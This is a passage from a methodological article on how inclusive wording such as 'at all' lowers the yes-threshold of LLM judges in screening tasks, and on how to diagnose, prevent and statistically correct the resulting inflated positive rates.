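Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of items. The model produced the shifts of 8 to 28 points on a single pair of business plans, which it judged 20 times per wording at a high temperature. In a separate test with an identical prompt, its estimated chance of choosing the first plan ranged from 68% to 92%. A pipeline's positive rate could move by 28 points only if a large share of its items were as uncertain as this pair. By contrast, Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the messages that two people had labelled the same way, which probably removed many of the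 borderline cases.

The measures differ too, and kappa can be low even when most labels stay the same. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the original prompt gave the majority answer in 94.7% of cases on yes/no tasks, which seems much less worrying than a kappa of 0.3. Some of the paper's figures also conflict, with overall agreement falling to 0.24 in the text but averaging 0.40 across the results by task.

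Some of the rewordings may also have changed the threshold. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A reader could understand a clumsy response without finding it easy to comprehend. Three people rated how similar the tasks were in pairs of these prompts, and the average score was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for differences in strictness.

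The amount of information in the prompt also matters. The minimal prompts in Pecher and colleagues' study gave no instructions, and some didn't list the possible answers. By that standard, "Does this message criticise the product? Answer yes or no" is already a clear prompt, even though it doesn't specify how much criticism is enough for a yes. Clear instructions didn't remove all the variation, and they increased it on some text classification tasks. All the models in the study had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

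Çelebi and Penczynski compared one-line category descriptions with full codebooks, the detailed instructions that researchers write for human annotators. With the one-line descriptions, changing the format had a significant effect on Qwen 3.5 9B in six of 12 comparisons and on GPT 5.4 in three. With the full codebooks, it had a significant effect on Qwen in none and on GPT in one. They suggest that if rewording changes the answers, the prompt is probably missing information the model needs. This is a useful warning sign, but stable accuracy doesn't prove that the threshold for answering yes is in the right place.

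Larger models were more robust in that study, while Bellibatlu and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. The two results are compatible because the first study compared a model of 9 billion parameters with one of 397 billion and with GPT 5.4, while the second compared three Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

The noise floor depends heavily on the items, the prompt and the model, so a figure from a published study can't replace one measured in the pipeline.

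### Giving people the same two questions

If people also change their answers when the wording changes, the new wording has probably changed the meaning. Subasic and colleagues asked ten annotators to rate 650 items using the same reworded instructions the models received. Their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, much higher than the models' agreement across wordings. People seem to have read the different versions as closer to the same task.

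*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) found a smaller contrast. Five open models and a group of people rated how offensive some texts were and identified the emotions in other texts. The study tested nine changes to the instructions for each task, such as reversing the order of the labels or adding definitions. Each person saw only one version of the instructions per task.

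Five of the nine changes significantly affected people's answers in the offensiveness task, and three of the nine did in the emotion task. Replacing the labels affected both people and models. The researchers conclude that reversed label order and typing errors affected people less than models, but reversing the labels still significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling a label changed their emotion ratings.

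The people and the models are hard to compare precisely, because only ten people answered each version of a question, while each model answered it 100 times. The smaller samples made people's answers look variable even when the change to the instructions was trivial. The models were also small or old by current standards.

A pipeline's owner can run a small version of this comparison. One group of people labels 50 borderline items using the plain question, and another labels the same items using the inclusive one. If both the people and the model say yes more often to the inclusive question, the model is probably following its meaning. If only the model's answers change, the cause is more likely bias or instability.

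### Asking the reversed question

To distinguish a lower threshold from a bias toward one answer word, the tester has to ask a reversed version of each question alongside the original. The reverse of the plain question could be "Is this message free of criticism of the product?" and the reverse of the inclusive one "Is this message completely free of criticism of the product?"

If the phrase raises the total number of "yes" answers to a question and its reverse, it has strengthened the model's preference for the word "yes".

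### Items that plainly lack the property

The sample should also include items that plainly lack the property, such as messages of pure praise. If adding "at all" leads the model to answer yes for these items, a lower threshold can't be the reason.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for judges that compare two answers. The researchers showed a judge two identical answers and asked which was better. The only correct verdict was a tie, so any preference was a false signal. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

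In the main study, two Qwen models compared 102 pairs of identical answers, once with a neutral prompt and once with a stricter one. Neither model preferred one copy to the other under either prompt. The researchers also tested whether the models could pick the better of two different answers. With the stricter prompt, success fell from 82.4% to 58.8% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 87.3% to 79.4% for Qwen3.6-35B. Qwen2.5 had started calling many of these pairs ties. The identical pairs alone would have made the two prompts look equally good. A screening test likewise needs clear positives, because a judge that always answers no would pass a test containing only negatives.

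Even with no errors on 102 items, the true error rate could be as high as 2.9% (the 95% upper limit). In the invented collection, which had 9,000 clear negatives, that rate would produce about 260 false positives, more than the number of true positives. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would take about 600 items without an error.

Each kind of negative item needs its own error rate. In an earlier test by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but it picked a winner on all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. The combined error rate of 67% described neither group. A screening pipeline may have a similar problem with blank messages or pages that failed to load.

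The most useful negative test cases are close to the topic. Zhu built short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each checklist point was known in advance. When an answer lacked a point, Zhu often inserted a sentence about something related. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present. A test with only points that were present would have missed the wrong acceptances and made this judge look almost perfect.

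For the headphone maker, good negatives would include a neutral question about battery life and a complaint about a rival's headphones. A complaint about late delivery would be a poor negative for testing "in any way", because someone could argue that delivery is part of the product.

### Messages of graded strength

A set of messages that range from no criticism to harsh criticism can show where the model's threshold is. Gary King and colleagues used a similar idea in surveys in 2004. They asked respondents to rate the same descriptions of imaginary people, so that differences in the ratings would reveal differences in how respondents used the scale.

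The tester could write ten messages at each of five levels, keep their length and topic similar, and ask people to confirm the order. The percentages below are invented.

| Strength of criticism | Example | Yes, plain question | Yes, if the threshold falls | Yes, if discrimination worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | The headphones fit perfectly. | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| **Slight** | The cable could be a little longer. | 10% | 85% | 35% |
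| **Moderate** | The cable is too short for my desk. | 60% | 98% | 60% |
| **Strong** | The cable broke within a month. | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| **Harsh** | Everything about these headphones is terrible. | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A lower threshold mainly adds "yes" answers for weaker criticism, leaving the rates for pure praise and harsh criticism unchanged. Poorer discrimination (a lower d′) produces more "yes" answers for pure praise and fewer for harsh criticism, so the rate varies less across levels. A stronger preference for "yes" can produce much the same pattern as a lower threshold, so the tester still needs the reversed question.

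In a small experiment, Usami and colleagues varied how many more requirements one answer met than the other, from one to five. When the difference was one requirement, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer in 94% of pairs with a neutral prompt. With a stricter prompt, it did so in only 50% and called the rest ties. This is consistent with a higher threshold for calling one answer better, but the researchers tested too few sizes of difference with the stricter prompt to rule out that it made the model worse at telling the answers apart.

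For "in any way", the messages should also vary in how closely the complaint relates to the product. They could range from complaints about the sound quality to complaints about the packaging, the website and the courier. If the inclusive question adds yes answers mainly for the least related complaints, the phrase is leading the model to count looser connections to the product rather than milder criticism.

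### What each explanation predicts

Real results may combine these patterns because more than one cause can be present. The table assumes that the inclusive wording has raised the positive rate or made the answers less consistent.

| Explanation | Changes from plain to inclusive | Question and its reverse | Items that plainly lack the property | Graded messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower threshold** | Mostly to yes, mainly on borderline items, and larger than under equivalent rewordings | Yeses to the reverse fall as yeses to the question rise | Still no | More yeses at the weaker levels, little change at the ends |
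| **Answer-word bias towards "yes"** | Mostly to yes, on uncertain items of any kind | Total yeses rise, with more items getting yes to both | Some yeses if the bias is strong | More yeses, but the shift goes the other way when the question is reversed |
| **Poorer discrimination** | In both directions, including on clear items | More contradictions, with little change in total yeses | More yeses | Flatter pattern, with more yeses to praise and fewer to harsh criticism |
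| **Noise** | No larger than under repeats and equivalent rewordings | No consistent change | Little or no change | Small changes, mainly near the threshold |

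## How to prevent the effect or correct for it

The simplest way to prevent the effect is to state the threshold in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from "at all" or "in any way".

### Writing the threshold into the question

"Does this message criticise the product in any way?" doesn't settle whether a wish for a longer cable counts, or a question about the battery, or a complaint about late delivery. A clearer prompt gives the least case that counts and the nearest case that doesn't, with an example of each:

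> Does this message mention at least one fault in the headphones, or one change the customer would like made to them? A single mild remark is enough, such as "The cable could be a little longer." A question that expresses no dissatisfaction is not enough, such as "How long does the battery last?" Ignore complaints about delivery, packaging or the website.

This version still catches mild criticism, but it no longer prompts the model to look for distant connections to the product. If the company wants only substantial criticism, it can keep the same structure and change the examples. "The cable is too short for my desk" could become the mildest criticism that counts, and "The cable could be a little longer" could become the closest example that doesn't.

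No published test appears to compare an inclusive question with a rewrite of this kind. The closest evidence comes from experiments that added definitions or examples to prompts, and their results are mixed.

In *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested four models on four labelling tasks, with and without definitions of the labels. Their 2024 preprint, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, gives detailed figures for three of the models. In one task, which resembles screening, the models labelled 3,480 online comments as toxic or not toxic. Adding a definition raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 69.5% to 73.1%, but lowered PaLM2's from 82.7% to 81.1% and Falcon-7B's from 31.4% to 24.2%.

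A judge that always answered no would have scored 83%, and the figures don't separate false positives from false negatives, so they can't show whether the definition changed the threshold for answering yes. All three models date from 2023.

Worked examples helped more in a newer experiment. Çelebi and Penczynski asked GPT 5.4 whether messages in an economics game were promises or empty talk. Replacing a one-line description with the full written definitions and background hardly changed its accuracy (73.2% and 74.2%). Adding 21 labelled examples to the one-line description raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. In two harder tasks about levels of strategic reasoning, the written material and the examples each helped a lot.

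"Criticism" is an everyday concept like "promise", so examples may show a model which messages count as criticism better than a long definition would. But the test left out messages that people had labelled differently, so the result gives little evidence about borderline items, where the examples would matter most.

The model's mistakes can show which cases the prompt needs to cover. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, had GPT-4o mark and categorise disease names in medical abstracts. With a short prompt, its precision was 0.38 and its recall 0.35. Adding the guidelines written for human annotators raised these to 0.57 and 0.39. After an expert revised the guidelines in response to the model's errors, precision reached 0.67 and recall 0.51.

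One common error was leaving out "tumor", which the guidelines counted as a disease. The model apparently applied a narrower meaning of "disease", and giving it a general definition hadn't corrected this. A pipeline's owner can correct similar errors in a screening prompt by labelling a small sample, comparing the model's answers with the labels, and adding a rule or example for each kind of disagreement. The owner then needs to test the revised prompt on different items.

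### Asking for a degree and choosing the cut-off later

The owner can also remove the threshold from the question. The model grades how strongly each message criticises the product, from 0 for no criticism to 3 for harsh criticism, and the owner then decides which grades count as a yes.

The best cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a model grades the invented collection of 10,000 documents from 0 to 3. A cut-off of 1 gives the same errors as the inclusive question, a cut-off of 2 gives the same errors as the plain one, and a cut-off of 3 is stricter than both. The last three columns show the total harm, measured in false positives, if one miss is as harmful as 1, 10 or 100 false positives.

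| Lowest grade that counts | Misses | False positives | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 740 | 744 | 780 | **1,140** |
| **2** | 20 | 170 | 190 | **370** | 2,170 |
| **3** | 80 | 10 | **90** | 810 | 8,010 |

Each cut-off gives the lowest total (in bold) for one of the three costs, even though the model's answers are the same. The owner needs labelled items to fill in such a table. If the labelled sample contains extra borderline items, the owner must give them less weight in the totals to match the mix in the full collection.

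Grading can also introduce errors. Atreja and colleagues found that asking for numerical scores instead of labels generally made models less accurate. On toxicity, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 68.6% and PaLM2's from 85.1% to 78.8%, though Falcon's rose. But their task was harder than choosing one of four described grades, because the prompts asked for a probability for every possible label and the probabilities had to add up to 1. Some failures were arithmetic errors, such as scores with the wrong total.

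A model may also use the scale unevenly, as Llama 3.1 8B did when it gave nearly every record it kept a score of 75 or above. A cut-off chosen on labelled items compensates for a model that grades everything one step too high, but no cut-off can help if the model gives almost everything the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score.

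The same model still wrote comments specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, the number it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its scores did. For screening, this suggests asking the model to list each criticism in a message if its grades prove useless. Checking how often the model uses each grade takes a few minutes and should be done before choosing a cut-off.

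### Matching the question to the answers

The wording should also change when the answers become graded. "Does this message criticise the product at all?" is a yes/no question, so it fits badly with answers that range from "no criticism" to "harsh criticism". A better question for those answers is "How strongly does this message criticise the product?"

In *The Effects of Mismatches Between Survey Question Stems and Response Options*, Smyth and Olson (2018) studied such mismatches in people, with 22 comparisons in a postal survey and a telephone survey. For example, some people were asked "How concerned are you about threats to personal privacy in America today?" and others "Are you concerned about threats to personal privacy in America today?" Both groups had the same four answer options, ranging from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned".

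The researchers reasoned that people asked a yes/no question first think of a yes or no and then look for the option that fits. A no fits only the lowest option, while a yes could fit any of the others. Someone who has pushed another person once in the past year might think "no, not really" and choose "never". Across the 22 comparisons, mismatched questions generally produced lower-quality data, and their answers often differed significantly from those to matched questions, especially when the questions were asked by telephone.

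The study didn't involve models, and a model may not go through these two steps. But matching the question to the answers takes no extra work and removes the need for "at all".

### Balanced wording

Survey researchers also balance questions by mentioning both answers, as in "Does this message criticise the product, or does it not?" In an experiment published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a fuel shortage. Support was 38.3% with the plain wording and 29.4% when the question ended with "or do you oppose such a law?"

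Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, tested whether a few extra words are enough to balance a question. In two national telephone surveys in 2002, they asked half the respondents whether the government "is or is not" doing enough to protect citizens' rights. The other half heard both positions in full. In the first survey, 67.4% of those who heard the short form said the government was doing enough, compared with 66.5% of those who heard the long form. In the second, the shares were 64.2% and 63.6%.

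They also checked how well answers to each form predicted answers to related questions. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant difference, in favour of the long form. A short "does or does not" therefore seems to work about as well as a full statement of both sides, at least for people. These two surveys had no unbalanced version, so the evidence that balancing changes answers comes from older work such as Schuman and Presser's.

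Balancing a question by stating both options is a remedy for acquiescence, but it doesn't raise a low threshold. If the question is "Does this message criticise the product at all, or does it not?", the slightest criticism is still enough for a yes. Balancing may also lead models to prefer whichever option comes first, so a test should try both orders.

### When to keep the inclusive question

Inclusive wording is still useful in a first stage meant to miss as little as possible. In the invented collection, it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 36 times as bad as a false positive.

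If the first stage of screening uses inclusive wording, a second stage should apply a stricter written definition to the items that pass, preferably with a person or a different model as the judge. Any published count should include only the items that pass both stages. Researchers should also check a random sample of the first stage's rejections, because those never reach the second stage.

### Correcting the positive rate

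The count can still be corrected with labelled items after the screening is finished. The usual formula comes from a 1978 paper by the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both derive it for LLM judges.

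The judge says yes to a share H of the true positives (its recall) and a share F of the true negatives (its false positive rate). If the true rate is θ, the positive rate must be:

positive rate = Hθ + F(1 − θ) = F + (H − F)θ

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by H − F gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true rate = (positive rate − F) / (H − F)

For the inclusive question in the 10,000-document example, this works out as:

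(0.0936 − 0.0755) / (0.98 − 0.0755) = 0.02

The correction turns 9.4% into the true 2%, but only because the example supplies the exact values of H and F. When positives are rare, a small error in F causes a large error in the result. If we had estimated F at 6.5% from a labelled sample, instead of the true 7.55%, the corrected rate would have been 3.1%, and an estimate of 10% would have made it negative.

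*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue with only three true negatives among its labelled items, and three of the four estimates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative estimates with zero. Zero is a possible rate, but an estimate at or below zero usually means that the labels can't distinguish a low rate from none.

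The formula also can't give a useful estimate if the judge never says yes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in one set of conversations, although some were present. Making a prompt much stricter to avoid false positives can cause the same problem.

### When the false positive rate doesn't carry over

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the true rate differs between the labelled items and the full collection, provided that H and F stay the same. They acknowledge that other features of the items, such as length or style, can break this assumption. With inclusive wording, the assumption is most likely to fail when the labelled items and the full collection have different shares of borderline items, because F rises with that share.

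The next table keeps the true rate at 2% and corrects each positive rate with the F measured when 8% of items were borderline.

| Borderline share | Inclusive question, uncorrected | Inclusive question, corrected | Plain question, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | −2.5% | 1.4% |
| 8% | 9.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 3.2% |

With 2% borderline items, correcting the estimate from the inclusive question makes it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The correction for the plain question carries over much better because that question's F depends less on borderline items.

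Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for different kinds of items, correcting each group's results and then combining them. The software must be able to identify the groups without reference labels, for example by separating long messages from short ones or posts from different forums. This helps only to the extent that the mix of items within each group stays stable.

Reusing error rates is even riskier when comparing groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used LLM judges to compare two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

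The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (H − F), the denominator of the correction formula. J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

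### Labelling a fresh random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids transferring error rates from another collection. People label a random sample of the collection itself, and the model labels everything. The estimate starts from the share of positives in the sample and adjusts it if the model said yes more or less often there than overall:

estimate = share of positives in the sample + λ × (positive rate overall − positive rate in the sample)

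In the original method, λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge whose answers are only weakly correlated with the true labels gets little weight.

Suppose people label 200 of the 10,000 documents and find five positives, or 2.5%. The model answers yes to the inclusive question for 21 of the 200, or 10.5%, compared with 9.4% of all 10,000. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many documents that get a yes. With the best λ for this example, about 0.21, the estimate falls from 2.5% to about 2.3%.

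The wording affects how much the model's answers add. The table gives 95% margins of error for the invented collection after people have labelled 200 random documents. These margins are rough because such a sample would contain only about four true positives.

| Method | Plain question | Inclusive question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels only | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.1 points | ±4.0 points |
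| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.9 points | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++, best λ | ±1.4 points | ±1.7 points |

A correction can remove the bias from inclusive wording, but the extra false positives still make the estimate less certain. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the estimate is less precise than if the researchers had ignored the model and counted the positives among the 200 labels. PPI++ is more precise, but it helps little with the inclusive question. In a much larger collection with the same mix, a margin of error of half a percentage point would take about 3,000 labels without the model, 2,400 with PPI++ and the inclusive question, and 1,700 with PPI++ and the plain question.

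Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that using a judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the items are positive and the judge is accurate. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they plotted was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

*Catching One in Five* recommends about 200 human labels for estimating a judge's error rates. In one example, Lee and colleagues also need about 200 to get a confidence interval 10 points wide when the positive rate is 30%. Neither figure suits a rare property, because an interval that wide cannot distinguish 2% from 4%.

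*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference need a sample chosen independently of the labels already seen, so reviewers' labels for only the items the model marked yes are not enough. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the sample's true rate differs from the collection's. That is a good reason to use Rogan-Gladen when the only labels come from an older collection and the kinds of items haven't changed. If the share of borderline items may have changed, a fresh random sample is safer.

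Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to statistical comparisons, such as whether one forum contains more criticism than another. Researchers can label some kinds of items more often, as long as they know each item's chance of selection. The method gives more weight to a difference between the human and model labels if the item was unlikely to be selected. Researchers can therefore label extra borderline items without making them seem more common than they are.

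Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of reducing wrong conclusions, including this method. Corrections of this type brought false discoveries down to the intended rate but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points, mostly because they widen the margins of error to reflect the real uncertainty, which leaves fewer differences statistically significant. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false discovery rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of conclusions were wrong overall.

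### What calibration and averaging leave unfixed

Calibration means adjusting a judge's scores or counts to fit reference labels. Correcting a count doesn't identify the wrong labels. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, the estimate for the invented collection is 2%, but the 936 documents that the inclusive question kept still include 740 false positives. A company reporting how common criticism is may need only the corrected figure. A platform that removes every post labelled yes needs a better question, human review, or a higher cut-off, which would reduce false positives but increase misses.

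Atreja and colleagues suggest combining the answers from several prompts, much as researchers combine labels from several people. This reduces the influence of any one odd phrasing. But if all the prompts contain "at all" or an equivalent, they share a low threshold for answering yes, and averaging doesn't correct it. Suppose six versions of the inclusive question give positive rates between 8.6% and 10.2%, averaging 9.4%. That average is a good estimate of how often the model says yes to inclusive questions, but it is still nearly five times the true rate.

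Close agreement between the six prompt versions could make the wrong figure look reliable. Mixing inclusive and plain prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because the average reflects a threshold somewhere between the two that nobody chose. Averaging makes sense once every version states the same intended threshold.

### What to report

Readers can judge a screening result only if they know what counted as a yes. Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting LLM-judge results, and Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested. For a yes/no pipeline, a useful report would include:

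- the intended definition, with the least case that counts and the nearest case that doesn't
- the full prompt, including any examples, and the cut-off if the answers were graded
- the exact model version and settings
- every other prompt and model tried, with its positive rate
- how the labelled items were chosen, and how many were positive, negative and borderline
- recall and the false positive rate, with confidence intervals
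- the positive rate before and after correction, the method used, and a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample

Fiedler adds that researchers should weaken their claims when the judge performs poorly, rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable answer. If the definition itself leaves many items unclear, researchers can report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest.

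### Testing again when the model changes

The same prompt may produce a different threshold in a newer version of a model. Zhang and Yang replaced three judge models with newer versions from the same families and kept the prompts unchanged. The judges scored machine-learning research proposals, so the results concern graded answers rather than yes/no answers.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% | Excess over repeated runs |
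|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Slightly stricter, but not clearly | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient, with nearly all scores the same | 59% | 14 points |

The third column shows how much of the list of top-scoring proposals changed. The last column is the better measure of the replacement's effect because it excludes changes that repeated runs of the same version also produce.

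Adjusting the new scores to match the old average didn't restore the old ranking. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear adjustment explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so shifting every score by the same amount could not have corrected the difference.

Zhang and Yang propose running a test of about 200 model calls before replacing a judge. The test first checks whether the new judge still separates good items from bad ones. If it doesn't, they recommend rejecting it. Next, if the ranking has changed by more than repeated runs would explain, they recommend scoring everything again or keeping the old judge. Finally, if only the average has moved, they recommend recalibrating. They set the exact limits by convention after seeing some of their data, so the limits are a starting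 point.

The test rejects a judge that gives more than half of the items the same score. This limit doesn't suit yes/no screening, because when positives are rare, a good judge should answer no to nearly everything. The owner of a yes/no pipeline can instead keep a labelled set of clear positives, borderline items and clear negatives, and run both versions on it. If recall or the false positive rate has changed, the old cut-off and Rogan-Gladen correction no longer apply.

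The labelled set may understate the change in strictness between model versions. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 test items and by 0.73 on a larger pool of proposals. Also running both versions on a random sample of current items would catch such a difference and needs no new labels.
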